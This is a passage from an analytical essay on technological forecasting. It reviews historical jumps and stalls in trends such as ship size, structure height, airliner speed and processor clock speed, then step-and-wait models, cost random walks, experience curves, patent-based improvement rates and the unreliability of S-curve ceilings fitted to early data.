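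The number of jumps also varies with the type of metric. Sixteen of the 38 metrics measure a feature that is desirable but isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six other product metrics were closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Those six had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

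Competition may explain the difference. If customers pay for a quality, manufacturers have a reason to sell each small improvement as soon as they can make it, so large gaps don't have time to build up. Few people compete year after year to build the tallest tower, so one wealthy builder can go far beyond the record. Six trends are too few to establish this, but they help reconcile two statements by AI Impacts. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that jumps of more than about ten years seem rare on "natural and desirable metrics". Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought, but most of those in her count came from product features.

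Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on a detail of the metric, as it does for the first Atlantic telegraph cable. In 1858 the cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. AI Impacts measured the speed of sending a 140-character message and found a jump of about 2,085 years. A message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so a metric based on long documents would have shown no progress.

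### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of trend

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of the next largest ship. It measured 22,990 tons under the British system of the time, which estimated a ship's capacity from its length and width. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years before the launch the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship.

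On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead by tonnage and 407 by weight. But the warships had not grown exponentially. Their tonnage followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date:

tonnage = A / (1869 − year)^(1/3)

The table compares this curve with an exponential one that grows by 0.46 percent a year. Both curves pass through the *Duke of Wellington* of 1852, which makes A about 9,665. The exponential also passes through the *Royal Sovereign*.

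| Year | Warship | Actual tonnage | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1701 | *Royal Sovereign* | 1,883 | 1,883 | 1,750 |
| 1795 | *Ville de Paris* | 2,351 | 2,900 | 2,300 |
| 1804 | *Hibernia* | 2,530 | 3,020 | 2,400 |
| 1839 | *Queen* | 3,104 | 3,540 | 3,110 |
| 1852 | *Duke of Wellington* | 3,759 | 3,759 | 3,759 |
| 1860 | *Warrior* | 6,039 | 3,900 | 4,650 |
| 1867 | *Inflexible* | 8,946 | 4,030 | 7,670 |

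On this exponential, a ship as big as the *Great Eastern* was due in about 2248, 390 years after her launch. AI Impacts gets 416 years because it fitted the trend somewhat differently. The hyperbola reaches her size about four weeks before its end date of 1869, so she was only 11 years ahead of that trend. By weight, she was 13 years ahead of it.

The hyperbola fits the earlier ships far better, but it can't hold for later ones because it predicts an infinitely large ship in 1869. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, and none had a greater gross tonnage until 1901. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere compared passenger ships by length and found that the others took 41 years to catch up with the *Great Eastern*. That measure doesn't depend on any fitted curve, but nobody could have calculated it in 1858.

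The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. It never filled its holds, and its owners sold it in 1864 after years of losses. It then laid the second telegraph cable on the list of ten. Its size reflects what Brunel could persuade investors to pay for at least as much as a change in what shipbuilders could do.

### Fifty technologies from an encyclopedia

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged, mostly from the Wikipedia article on each, whether its progress had been abrupt. He decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24 percent of the list), including those in printing, aviation and radar.

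This sample is fairer, but the measurements are much weaker. Sempere did not calculate how many years of progress each jump represented, and he acknowledged that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. He estimated that 4 of the 50, or 8 percent, would meet AI Impacts' standard, assuming that a closer study would find a third of the big jumps large and robust.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the organisation had already studied eight of the fifty. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found three of those seven to be large and robust. That roughly matches his assumption of a third, but seven cases are too few to establish the proportion.

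The researcher also objected that some entries on the list were broad, like robotics, and others narrow, like condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it's more likely to contain at least one jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere sorted his entries by breadth and found big jumps in 24 percent of the entries in each group, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group.

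Another commenter argued that with enough hindsight and enough archives, anyone can find a metric on which an advance looks gradual, and that it would be better to ask whether the advance surprised people who had to make decisions. The Atlantic flight partly supports him, since it was a jump for ocean travel but an ordinary step for aviation. But surprise depends on who was paying attention, so it is even harder to count than jumps. A third objection was to Sempere's inclusion of petroleum among the jumps. Nobody was trying to increase petroleum use, and the commenter thought the relevant question was whether heating a home or travelling a long distance had suddenly become easier.

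Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Leaving out printing, he measured how long each technology with a big jump had taken to reach it, starting from 1750 or from the technology's own beginning if that was later. The eleven waits averaged 88 years, which suggests a chance of about 1 percent a year, but only for technologies that eventually jump, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. If the other 38 technologies each went 150 years without a big jump, the total rises from 969 years to 6,669, and the rate falls to 0.16 percent a year. Sempere's own estimate for large robust jumps in any technology is about 0.1 percent a year. This matches AI Impacts' average, but partly by coincidence, because that average includes thousands of years of ancient history.

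### A jump is not a restart

Neither survey estimates the chance that a stalled technology will start improving again. When AI Impacts measures a jump, it subtracts the years since the last record, so progress that only makes up for lost time counts as zero. If a technology that had been gaining 2 units a year stalls for 50 years and then gains 100 units at once, AI Impacts would count no jump, even though the stall has ended.

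A restart can also begin without a jump. AI Impacts found no jumps in the land speed record when it measured each new record against the whole history, but around the time of the first jet-powered cars, the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour. This change in slope would matter far more to a forecaster than whether any single run was ten years ahead of the trend.

Conversely, a jump does not require a stall. The Royal Navy's ships were growing faster than ever when *Warrior* appeared.

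The two kinds of event may still be related. Grace noticed sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She concluded that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but called this a quick observation that needed checking. The *Great Eastern* is a counterexample, since record ship size stalled for forty years after that ship.

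In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) found that major advances often came soon after lesser-known ones, which had ended a long period of stagnation. For example, the intensity of artificial light had hardly improved for centuries before 1800 and rose slowly until the 1930s. Then came electrical discharge lamps and argon flashes, followed by the laser in 1960, after which the record intensity doubled every six months for more than 15 years.

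But Korzekwa started from famous advances and looked back, so the stalls he found had all ended. He warns that people had suggested most of his cases as possible jumps, and he puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at about 50 percent. To estimate how often stalls end, a researcher would have to list trends without knowing their later history, identify stalls by a fixed rule, and follow each for the same number of years. Trends that stayed flat would then count as much as those that recovered. Flat trends rarely appear on lists of great inventions, but three well-known metrics show how long a stall can last.

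### Tall structures after the pyramids

In about a century, the Egyptians built five successive pyramids that were each the tallest structure in the world. The first was the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, and the last reached 146.5 metres. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, Djoser was about 9,000 years ahead of the previous trend, and the next pyramid, at Meidum, was about 1,000 years ahead.

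Nobody then built anything taller for almost 3,900 years, until Lincoln Cathedral's spire in 1311. The total of 88 includes two jumps from the start of this history but does not reflect the stall that followed. Anyone who had seen the record more than double in a century would have had good reason to expect taller pyramids.

If a pyramid's shape stays the same, its volume grows with the cube of its height, so one twice as tall needs eight times the stone and is far more expensive. A spire or an iron tower needs much less material for its height, but builders also needed a reason to put one up, and the height record depended on the wishes of kings and bishops as much as on technique.

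Lincoln's spire, at about 160 metres, kept the all-time record for another 573 years. The Washington Monument beat it in 1884 by about 9 metres. Until then the record had risen by an average of only 1.4 centimetres a year since the earliest structure in the data, so 9 metres amounted to nearly 680 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the 573 years that had passed leaves a jump of 106 years. A monument 1.5 metres shorter would still have ended the stall but would not have counted as a jump.

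The Eiffel Tower followed in 1889, at 300 metres. It was nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the all-time height record, because the long stall had made the average rate of increase so low. The record for the tallest structure still standing was lower, since old spires had collapsed or burned, and it had been rising by about 2.2 metres a year since 1874. The tower was only 54 years ahead of that trend.

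### The speed of airliners

Airliner cruising speeds tripled between the late 1930s and 1958, from about 300 km/h for the Douglas DC-3 to about 900 km/h for the Boeing 707. The Boeing 787 still flies at about 900 km/h. If speeds had kept rising by 27 km/h a year, the average over that earlier period, airliners would now cruise at about 2,750 km/h.

Unlike pyramid builders, aircraft engineers soon showed that they could build much faster airliners. Concorde carried passengers at about 2,150 km/h from 1976 until Air France and British Airways withdrew it in 2003. No faster airliner has entered service since then, and the fastest one passengers can board today is much slower than Concorde.

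Drag from shock waves made supersonic flight expensive. At cruising speed, Concorde's wings produced about 7 units of lift for each unit of drag, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747, so Concorde needed more than twice the thrust per tonne of aircraft. It had only about 100 seats. Its sonic boom led the United States to ban civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Airlines asked manufacturers for aircraft that made travel cheaper instead, and the fuel that new jets burn per passenger fell by nearly half between the late 1960s and the mid-2010s.

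The stall in supersonic passenger flight may still end. In 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. But a forecaster who took Concorde as proof that progress would soon restart would have been wrong for half a century.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock sets how many steps it can take each second. Intel's fastest chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, growing about 45 percent a year. Intel's fastest desktop processor in 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts, so growth since 2004 had averaged 2.5 percent a year. At the earlier rate, clocks would have reached several thousand gigahertz by 2024.

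Smaller transistors had made the earlier growth possible. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

C is its capacitance (a measure of how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and reduce its voltage by the same factor, the clock can run faster, but each transistor uses so much less power that the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre.

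The supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on above a certain threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 thousandths of a volt can increase this leakage up to tenfold. By the mid-2000s, supply voltages had levelled off at around one volt.

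The table shows what happens when engineers then make transistors 1.4 times smaller in each direction. Each number is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance of each | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
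| Heat per square millimetre | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If the voltage stays fixed and the clock gets faster, a chip's heat doubles with each generation. Even at a constant clock speed, heat rises by 40 percent if every transistor keeps switching. In 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 and turned to chips with two processors, or cores, that work side by side.

Lithography was still improving, so manufacturers had more transistors every year and used them to add cores. The gain depends on how much of a program can run in parallel. Gene Amdahl's formula of 1967 is

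speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

where p is the share of the work that can be divided and N is the number of cores. With 16 cores, a program that is 95 percent divisible runs about 9 times as fast, and one that is 50 percent divisible runs only 1.9 times as fast. No number of cores can make the second program more than twice as fast.

Graphics processors take this approach furthest. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has a clock of just under 2 gigahertz, about half that of the 2004 Pentium 4. Its thousands of small arithmetic units can perform up to 67 trillion calculations a second, compared with about 15 billion for the Pentium 4. Calculations per second kept increasing through 2004 with a change of design, although clock speed has been stalled for more than twenty years.

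A forecaster in 2005 who correctly predicted that computing would keep improving could therefore still have been wrong to expect much faster clocks. The difference mattered to anyone whose program couldn't run in parallel. Designers found ways for a single core to do more work in each clock cycle, so these programs still sped up, but much more slowly than in the 1990s.

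## Steps and waits: forecasting when the next improvement comes

Surveys of past jumps pool very different technologies, so they are little help to a manufacturer trying to predict when a particular lamp or screen will next improve. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced the performance curves of 14 technologies in four markets. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) describes the result as steps separated by intervals of limited improvement, rather than a single S-curve.

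A technology that improves in steps can lose its lead and regain it. Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, tracked 36 technologies in seven markets and measured each by the best product on sale. In lighting, they compared gas-discharge and arc-discharge lamps, which both make light by passing a current through a gas. Gas discharge stagnated for many years while arc discharge improved every few years and overtook it. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and retook the lead. A forecaster who extended the flat part of its curve would have predicted no such improvement.

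Of the 36 technologies, 55 percent overtook the best existing technology at some point. Only 8 percent of the cases of overtaking came from new companies whose technology started out worse than the leading one, as in Christensen's theory of disruption.

### The Step And Wait model

Sood and Tellis then built a forecasting model around this pattern with two colleagues. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), they collected 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, screens and data storage. Their Step And Wait model assumes that performance stays constant for a while, rises in one step, then stays constant again. It separately estimates the size of the next step and the wait before it.

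The steps and waits both come from gamma distributions, which describe quantities that can't be negative. The shape parameter controls how much the values vary around their average. With a shape of 1, most waits are short but a few are very long, and a larger shape makes the waits more alike.

Many technologies have taken only a few steps, too few to estimate an average wait reliably. The model therefore combines each technology's own record with those of the others. If no other information is used, its formula for the expected wait can be rearranged as

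expected wait = w × own average + (1 − w) × group average

w = K × n / (K × n + c)

Here n is the number of waits observed so far, K is the shape parameter, and c is larger when the technologies in the group resemble one another. Suppose K is 1, c is 2 and the group's average wait is five years. A technology whose first two waits averaged 15 years has an expected wait of 10 years. After eight waits with the same average, the estimate rises to 13 years. For a technology with no waits observed yet, the model forecasts the group's average of five years.

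The full version also adjusts for covariates, or facts about each technology such as its year of introduction and the number of competing technologies. Newer technologies improved in larger steps after shorter waits. When more technologies competed, steps were smaller and waits longer, possibly because money and researchers were divided among them. The effect of age is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of technology, since the oldest technologies in the sample are lamps and batteries and many of the newest store or transmit data.

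### The chance of a step within five years

Gas-discharge lamps had an average wait of 14.02 years and an average step of 0.27 in natural logarithms. If waits follow an exponential distribution, which is a gamma distribution with a shape of 1, the chance of at least one step within t years is

chance = 1 − e^(−t / average wait)

For five years, this gives a probability of 1 − e^(−5/14.02), or 30 percent, that a step occurs. A step of average size would raise efficacy by a factor of e^0.27, a gain of 31 percent. The most likely outcome over five years is therefore no improvement. The expected gain is about 10 percent, but this averages the likely case of no improvement with the less likely case of a much larger gain.

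The table applies the same calculation to some of the other technologies.

| Technology | Average wait (years) | Chance of a step in five years | Gain from an average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | 19.7 | 22% | 12% |
| Gas-discharge lamp | 14.0 | 30% | 31% |
| Optical data storage | 10.8 | 37% | 260% |
| Galvanic cell (battery) | 5.7 | 58% | 40% |
| Cathode-ray screen | 3.6 | 75% | 46% |
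| Liquid-crystal screen | 3.3 | 78% | 65% |
| Magnetic data storage | 1.25 | 98% | 42% |

If waits are exponential, the chance of a step in gas-discharge lamps within five years stays at 30 percent however long ago the last step was. With a shape parameter of 2 and the same average wait, the chance would rise with the time since the last step, from 16 percent just after it to 37 percent after ten years without another.

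Evidence from electronic components does not support the idea that a technology can be overdue for an advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether the probability of an advance depended on the time since the last one. If anything, it fell slightly as time passed, but the decline was indistinguishable from chance once they allowed for slow changes in how often advances occurred. Longer waits also tended to go with smaller steps, with a correlation of −0.32 across the 25 technologies in the Step And Wait study.

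A technology that overtakes its rival may not stay ahead, as liquid-crystal and cathode-ray screens show. Liquid-crystal screens first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it decisively in 2001. Sony had continued to invest in tubes, while Samsung backed liquid crystals and became the world's largest maker of liquid-crystal monitors. Sood and colleagues suggest that their model could have helped Sony invest in liquid crystals in time.

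Their own figures make this doubtful for the short run. The two technologies had almost the same average wait, so if waits were exponentially distributed, the next step had a 48 percent chance of coming from the tubes. If the liquid-crystal lead in 1996 was smaller than one step, the tubes had an almost even chance of regaining it. The difference was clearer over the longer run, because dividing the average step by the average wait gives growth of about 0.15 a year for liquid crystals and 0.10 for tubes. Over 20 years, that gap would multiply the ratio of liquid-crystal to tube performance by about 2.7. But these averages come from the whole record, including years after 1996, so Sony's managers could not have known them at the time.

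### Why "no change" was hard to beat

For their holdout test, Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and forecast each technology's performance from its earlier record. They compared their model with several others, including exponential, logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves and a forecast that performance would stay at its last known level. The exponential curve assumes constant percentage growth, while the other three curves are S-shaped.

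The table shows the median error across the 25 technologies. The errors are in logarithms, so 0.20 means forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.22 on average, and 0.45 means a factor of about 1.57.

| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

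A forecast of no change was more accurate than every smooth curve that used only past performance. The curves did worse because they predicted some improvement every year, while many of the technologies did not improve for years at a time. Their starting points were not the cause, since Sood and colleagues had adjusted each curve to pass through the last known value.

A smooth curve with the long-run growth rate of gas-discharge lamps, for example, rises by 0.019 a year. If no step arrives within five years, the curve's average error over that period is 0.06, while the "no change" forecast is exactly right. If a step arrives in the first year, the curve's error is 0.21 and the "no change" error is 0.27, so the curve is better but still far off. A step has only a 30 percent chance of arriving within five years, so "no change" will usually be more accurate.

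The technologies also seem to have improved less than usual between 2005 and 2009. The median growth rate in the sample was 0.15 a year. If a technology had grown steadily at that rate, a forecast of "no change" would have had an average error of 0.45, almost twice the median error in the test. Part of the difference comes from using a median, which gives little weight to a few very large steps.

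The Step And Wait model's advantage depends heavily on whether errors are summarized by the median or the mean. Among the models with covariates, it has a median error of 0.13, less than half that of any other. But the mean of its 25 errors is 0.41, the same as for the logistic curve and almost the same as the exponential's 0.42. The model was exactly right for five technologies, almost certainly because it predicted no step and none came. The exponential curve did better on all six of the technologies where the model did worst. One of these was the LED, for which every model with covariates was wrong by a factor of three or more.

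The results also depend on the scale used to measure error. When Sood and colleagues expressed each error as a share of the technology's performance level, adding covariates raised their model's median error from 5 to 7 percent. Three of the smooth curves with covariates also had a median error of 7 percent.

The model did well on the typical technology, which may matter most to someone planning next year's product range. A company worried about being overtaken cares more about the few technologies that improve enormously, and the test gives no evidence that the model is better at predicting those.

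A five-year window also can't show whether the model predicts long waits correctly. Twelve of the 25 technologies had average waits of five years or more, so a model could score perfectly on many of them by never predicting a step. Finding out whether a predicted wait of 14 years was better than one of 25 would take several decades. And because all the windows covered the same years, the financial crisis of 2008 may have affected many of the results at once. Repeating the test from many starting dates would have shown how much the results depended on that period.

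Finally, some of the flatness comes from how the data were recorded. Sood and colleagues counted only products on sale, so a laboratory could have made steady progress during a recorded stall. Buyers still had no better products to choose from, but an engineer with access to unpublished results might have known that the stall was about to end.

### Advances in electronic components

A much larger set of products shows a similar pattern. M'Hamdi and Jeong combined the catalogues of two electronics distributors, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1.74 million product records and tracked individual specifications, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. For each specification, they calculated the 99th percentile of each year's products and defined the frontier as the highest such value so far. They reversed the scale where lower values are better.

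They counted an advance whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26 percent between observations. In 29 specifications they chose by hand, they found 63 episodes of one or more advances in successive years, of which 49 (78 percent) lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, that first advance supplied on average 79 percent of the total improvement, measured in logarithms.

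These figures exaggerate the contrast between steps and stalls. The frontier can't fall, so ordinary variation in the best products of each year becomes a series of rises and flat stretches. Starting each period with an advance also concentrates some of the gain in the first year. Suppose a specification gains an average of 0.04 a year, and a period begins with an unusually good year of 0.20. If the next two years are average, the first year supplies 71 percent of the three-year gain without any stall. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their data with models of smooth progress to show that a special mechanism causes the pattern.

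Their forecasting test is more informative. They extended the data to 204 specifications and tested whether a statistical model could predict which ones would advance in a given year. A simple version used four facts about each frontier's history, such as its recent change and the time since its last advance. Another version added 20 market indicators, including the number of products, competition among manufacturers and the movement of products below the frontier. To predict each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained the models only on data from earlier years.

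M'Hamdi and Jeong scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a specification that advanced as more likely to advance than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Adding the market indicators lowered AUC by an average of 0.042, and lowered it in 15 of the 19 years. The indicators also made the model overconfident. Of the specifications it gave a 30 to 40 percent chance of advancing, only 10 percent did.

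Even the simple version had little skill at assigning probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance and what happened, was 0.0980, where lower is better. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or 10.9 percent. A constant forecast of 10.9 percent for every specification and year would have scored 0.0975. Nobody could have known the exact rate in advance, but an approximate one would have scored almost as well.

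The market indicators most likely failed because the model had too many of them for the number of advances. The earliest version learned from only 55 examples, and with so few, a model can find chance patterns in 24 predictors that do not recur. Missing data probably made this worse. In 2016, one of the two years with the largest losses, 32 percent of the entries for the added indicators were missing, compared with 11 percent in the data the model had learned from.

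M'Hamdi and Jeong still found an average loss after leaving out two bad years, and a more flexible kind of model did no better. But the catalogues contained no prices or sales figures. A component listed by five manufacturers might sell in thousands or in billions, which would affect their incentive to improve it. The test therefore counts against these 20 indicators, but better information about demand might still help.

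### Costs as a random walk

The evidence on costs is more encouraging for forecasters. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) describes a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and is negative if costs are falling. The forecast for a future year is the latest cost plus μ for each year ahead. This is like the "no change" forecast with an average rate of improvement added.

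The model also implies how wrong such a forecast should be. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the expected squared error as

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of the yearly noise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from the slight error in the estimated drift, which is repeated every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift matters more than future shocks.

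The price of solar panels fell by about 11 percent a year over a 41-year record. The yearly change in the logarithm of the price had a mean (μ) of −0.121 and a standard deviation (K) of 0.153. If that trend continues, the price after ten years should be 30 percent of its starting level. With 40 past changes to estimate the trend from, the typical error in the log forecast is 0.153 × √(10 + 100/40) = 0.54, or a factor of 1.7 in price. One typical error in either direction gives a range of 17 to 51 percent of the starting price. With only five past changes, the typical error would be a factor of 2.3.

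Yet the direction of the price change is much more certain over ten years than over one, because the drift accumulates in proportion to time while the shocks partly cancel. If the noise follows a normal distribution, these figures give a 78 percent chance that the price will fall next year and a 99 percent chance that it will be lower in ten years.

Good and bad years sometimes come in runs, which makes actual forecast errors larger than the simple formula implies. Lafond and colleagues therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. With the average carry-over they used, typical errors are about 17 percent larger.

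To test such formulas, they made forecasts as if from successive dates in the past. At each date, they estimated the drift from five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. They then checked whether the errors were about as large as the model implied, and found that the method worked reasonably well. This test does not measure accuracy, so a forecast can be wrong by a factor of two and still count in the model's favour if the model implied that errors of that size were likely.

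The data also favour technologies that kept improving. Lafond and colleagues used 51 of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had selected because their costs improved at a statistically significant rate. A technology that had stalled for most of its record might not have qualified. Many of those that did qualify are industrial chemicals with records of less than 20 years. The test is good evidence that past rates help forecast technologies known to be improving, but it can't show how often an improving technology stalls.

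### Experience curves

Engineers and economists often forecast costs from production instead of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that aircraft became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, assumes that the cost of each unit falls by a constant percentage whenever cumulative production doubles:

log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

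For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.380. The price therefore fell by 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, since 2^(−0.380) is about 0.77. The fall was 44 percent for transistors and 5 percent for wind turbines.

In these tests on past data, experience curves performed only slightly better than the simple time trend, even though the curves used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

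This is because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. One year's output is a small addition to everything made before, so even a boom or a slump barely affects the total. If production grows by about 10 percent a year, their approximation implies that the yearly growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth of production itself. When cumulative production grows steadily, an experience curve and a time trend give the same forecast. For solar panels, the two forecasts are very close. Cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year in logarithms, and multiplying that by −0.380 gives −0.121, the same drift as in the time trend.

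The two methods' forecasts should differ most when production changes abruptly. A government that plans to subsidise a rapid expansion of solar power needs to know whether the expansion itself will reduce costs. It can't learn this from a time trend, and it can use an experience curve to estimate the reduction only if production causes costs to fall. Lower prices also make people buy more, so some of the historical relationship between production and costs may exist because falling costs increased production.

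Lafond and colleagues report that a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth found experience curves vastly better than time trends for forecasting, while a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and others found the two about equally good. The Lafond study's own result agrees with Nagy's, but it used a very similar dataset, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

### Estimating rates from patents

These methods need a history of costs or performance, which many technologies lack. Patents offer a substitute because they exist for almost every industry and cite earlier patents. Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee's *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (2015) compared patents with measured rates of improvement in 28 technologies. Technologies improved faster when their patents were cited often and soon after publication. A measure that combined the two had a correlation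 of 0.76 with the rate of improvement, so it accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in that rate between technologies.

Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Magee (2020) later found that they could better predict how fast a technology improves from how central its patents are in the citation network. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths connecting earlier inventions with later ones. Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) applied this measure to 1,757 technologies covering 97 percent of US patents. They estimated improvement rates ranging from 1.9 percent a year for some hair-removal devices to 229 percent for some kinds of network software. They derived the relationship from about 30 technologies with known performance, and most of the other estimates are hard to check because nobody has measured how fast those technologies improve.

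Forward tests of these methods are limited. Benson and Magee reported that their measure appeared to have predictive power more than ten years ahead, but they compared it with long-run average rates, so their result is little evidence of whether patents can reveal a coming change of slope. Triulzi and his colleagues fitted their model to some technologies and used it to predict others. This tests whether the model works beyond the technologies used to build it, but they did not make predictions for later years. A stricter test would use only the patents available on a given date to forecast improvement after it, and would check whether they could have been used to predict stalls and restarts.

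Patent counts are not a reliable substitute for these measures. Magee and others, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where yearly patent output did not grow exponentially.

### How many steps fit into a forecast

Cost trends can be forecastable even if product frontiers advance in steps that are hard to time, partly because costs combine many small improvements. The price of a solar panel reflects the cost of materials, the size of factories, the share of faulty panels and many other things, which can improve at different times. The sum of these improvements is smoother than any one of them. The frontier of a single specification moves only when someone sells a better product. In the component catalogues, the typical specification had only 1.46 percent of its products within a quarter of the frontier, so an average over all products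 could keep changing while the frontier stood still.

The length of the forecast matters just as much. Suppose steps are the same size and arrive independently at a constant average rate. If a forecaster expects N steps in a period, the typical error in the total gain is 1/√N of the expected gain. The table applies this formula to average waits from the Step And Wait study.

| Technology | Steps expected in 5 years | Typical error | Steps expected in 20 years | Typical error |
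|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-discharge lamps | 0.36 | 167% | 1.4 | 84% |
| Liquid-crystal screens | 1.5 | 81% | 6.1 | 41% |
| Magnetic data storage | 4 | 50% | 16 | 25% |

A 20-year trend is therefore useful for forecasting magnetic storage, but a forecast for gas-discharge lamps remains very uncertain because it depends on one or two steps. Real steps also vary in size, which makes all these errors larger.

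This calculation and the random walk both assume that the average rate stays the same. That assumption failed for hard-disk density in the early 2010s, when growth slowed sharply. A forecaster who had averaged over dozens of earlier steps would have precisely estimated a rate that no longer applied.

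## Forecasting the ceiling: why fitted S-curves mislead

A forecast that assumes a constant average rate of improvement can't predict a slowdown like the one in hard-disk density. An S-curve can in principle, because its formula includes a ceiling. A computer will estimate that ceiling from almost any rising series, but the estimate is least reliable early in a technology's life, when a forecast would be most useful.

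### Two ceilings, one early record

In the logistic function, P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))), the ceiling is K and the inflection point is t0. Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

P(t) ≈ K × e^(r(t − t0)) = (K × e^(−r × t0)) × e^(rt)

Early measurements therefore determine the growth rate r and the number in the first pair of brackets, which combines the ceiling K and the inflection point t0, but they don't determine K and t0 separately. A ceiling ten times higher with an inflection point ln(10)/r years later gives the same number.

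The table shows two such curves, both with r at 0.5 per year.

| Year | Ceiling 100, inflection in year 10 | Ceiling 1,000, inflection in year 14.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 4.95 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 15 | 92 | 549 |
| 25 | 99.9 | 995 |

The curves stay within 5 percent of each other until year 4, so modest measurement errors would hide the difference, but by year 25 they differ tenfold.

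A logistic curve falls below the exponential it tracks early on by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 5 percent of the ceiling it is 5 percent below, and at the inflection point it is 50 percent below, or one doubling behind. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, a forecaster could not tell from a single reading at the inflection point that growth had slowed.

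Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by separating growth from damping. The logistic function follows from

yearly gain = r × P × (1 − P/K)

The damping term in brackets stays close to 1 while P is small, so early data contain a lot of information about r and almost none about K. After the inflection point this reverses. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that simulated measurements from the early and middle part of a logistic curve left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

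Real damping may not follow the logistic formula. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a process that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows down. Even unlimited perfect measurements from before the slowdown would be consistent with any higher ceiling.

They also simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from five noisy data points before the inflection point. Over 500 trials the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look more accurate than it is, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the middle of that range is the true ceiling.

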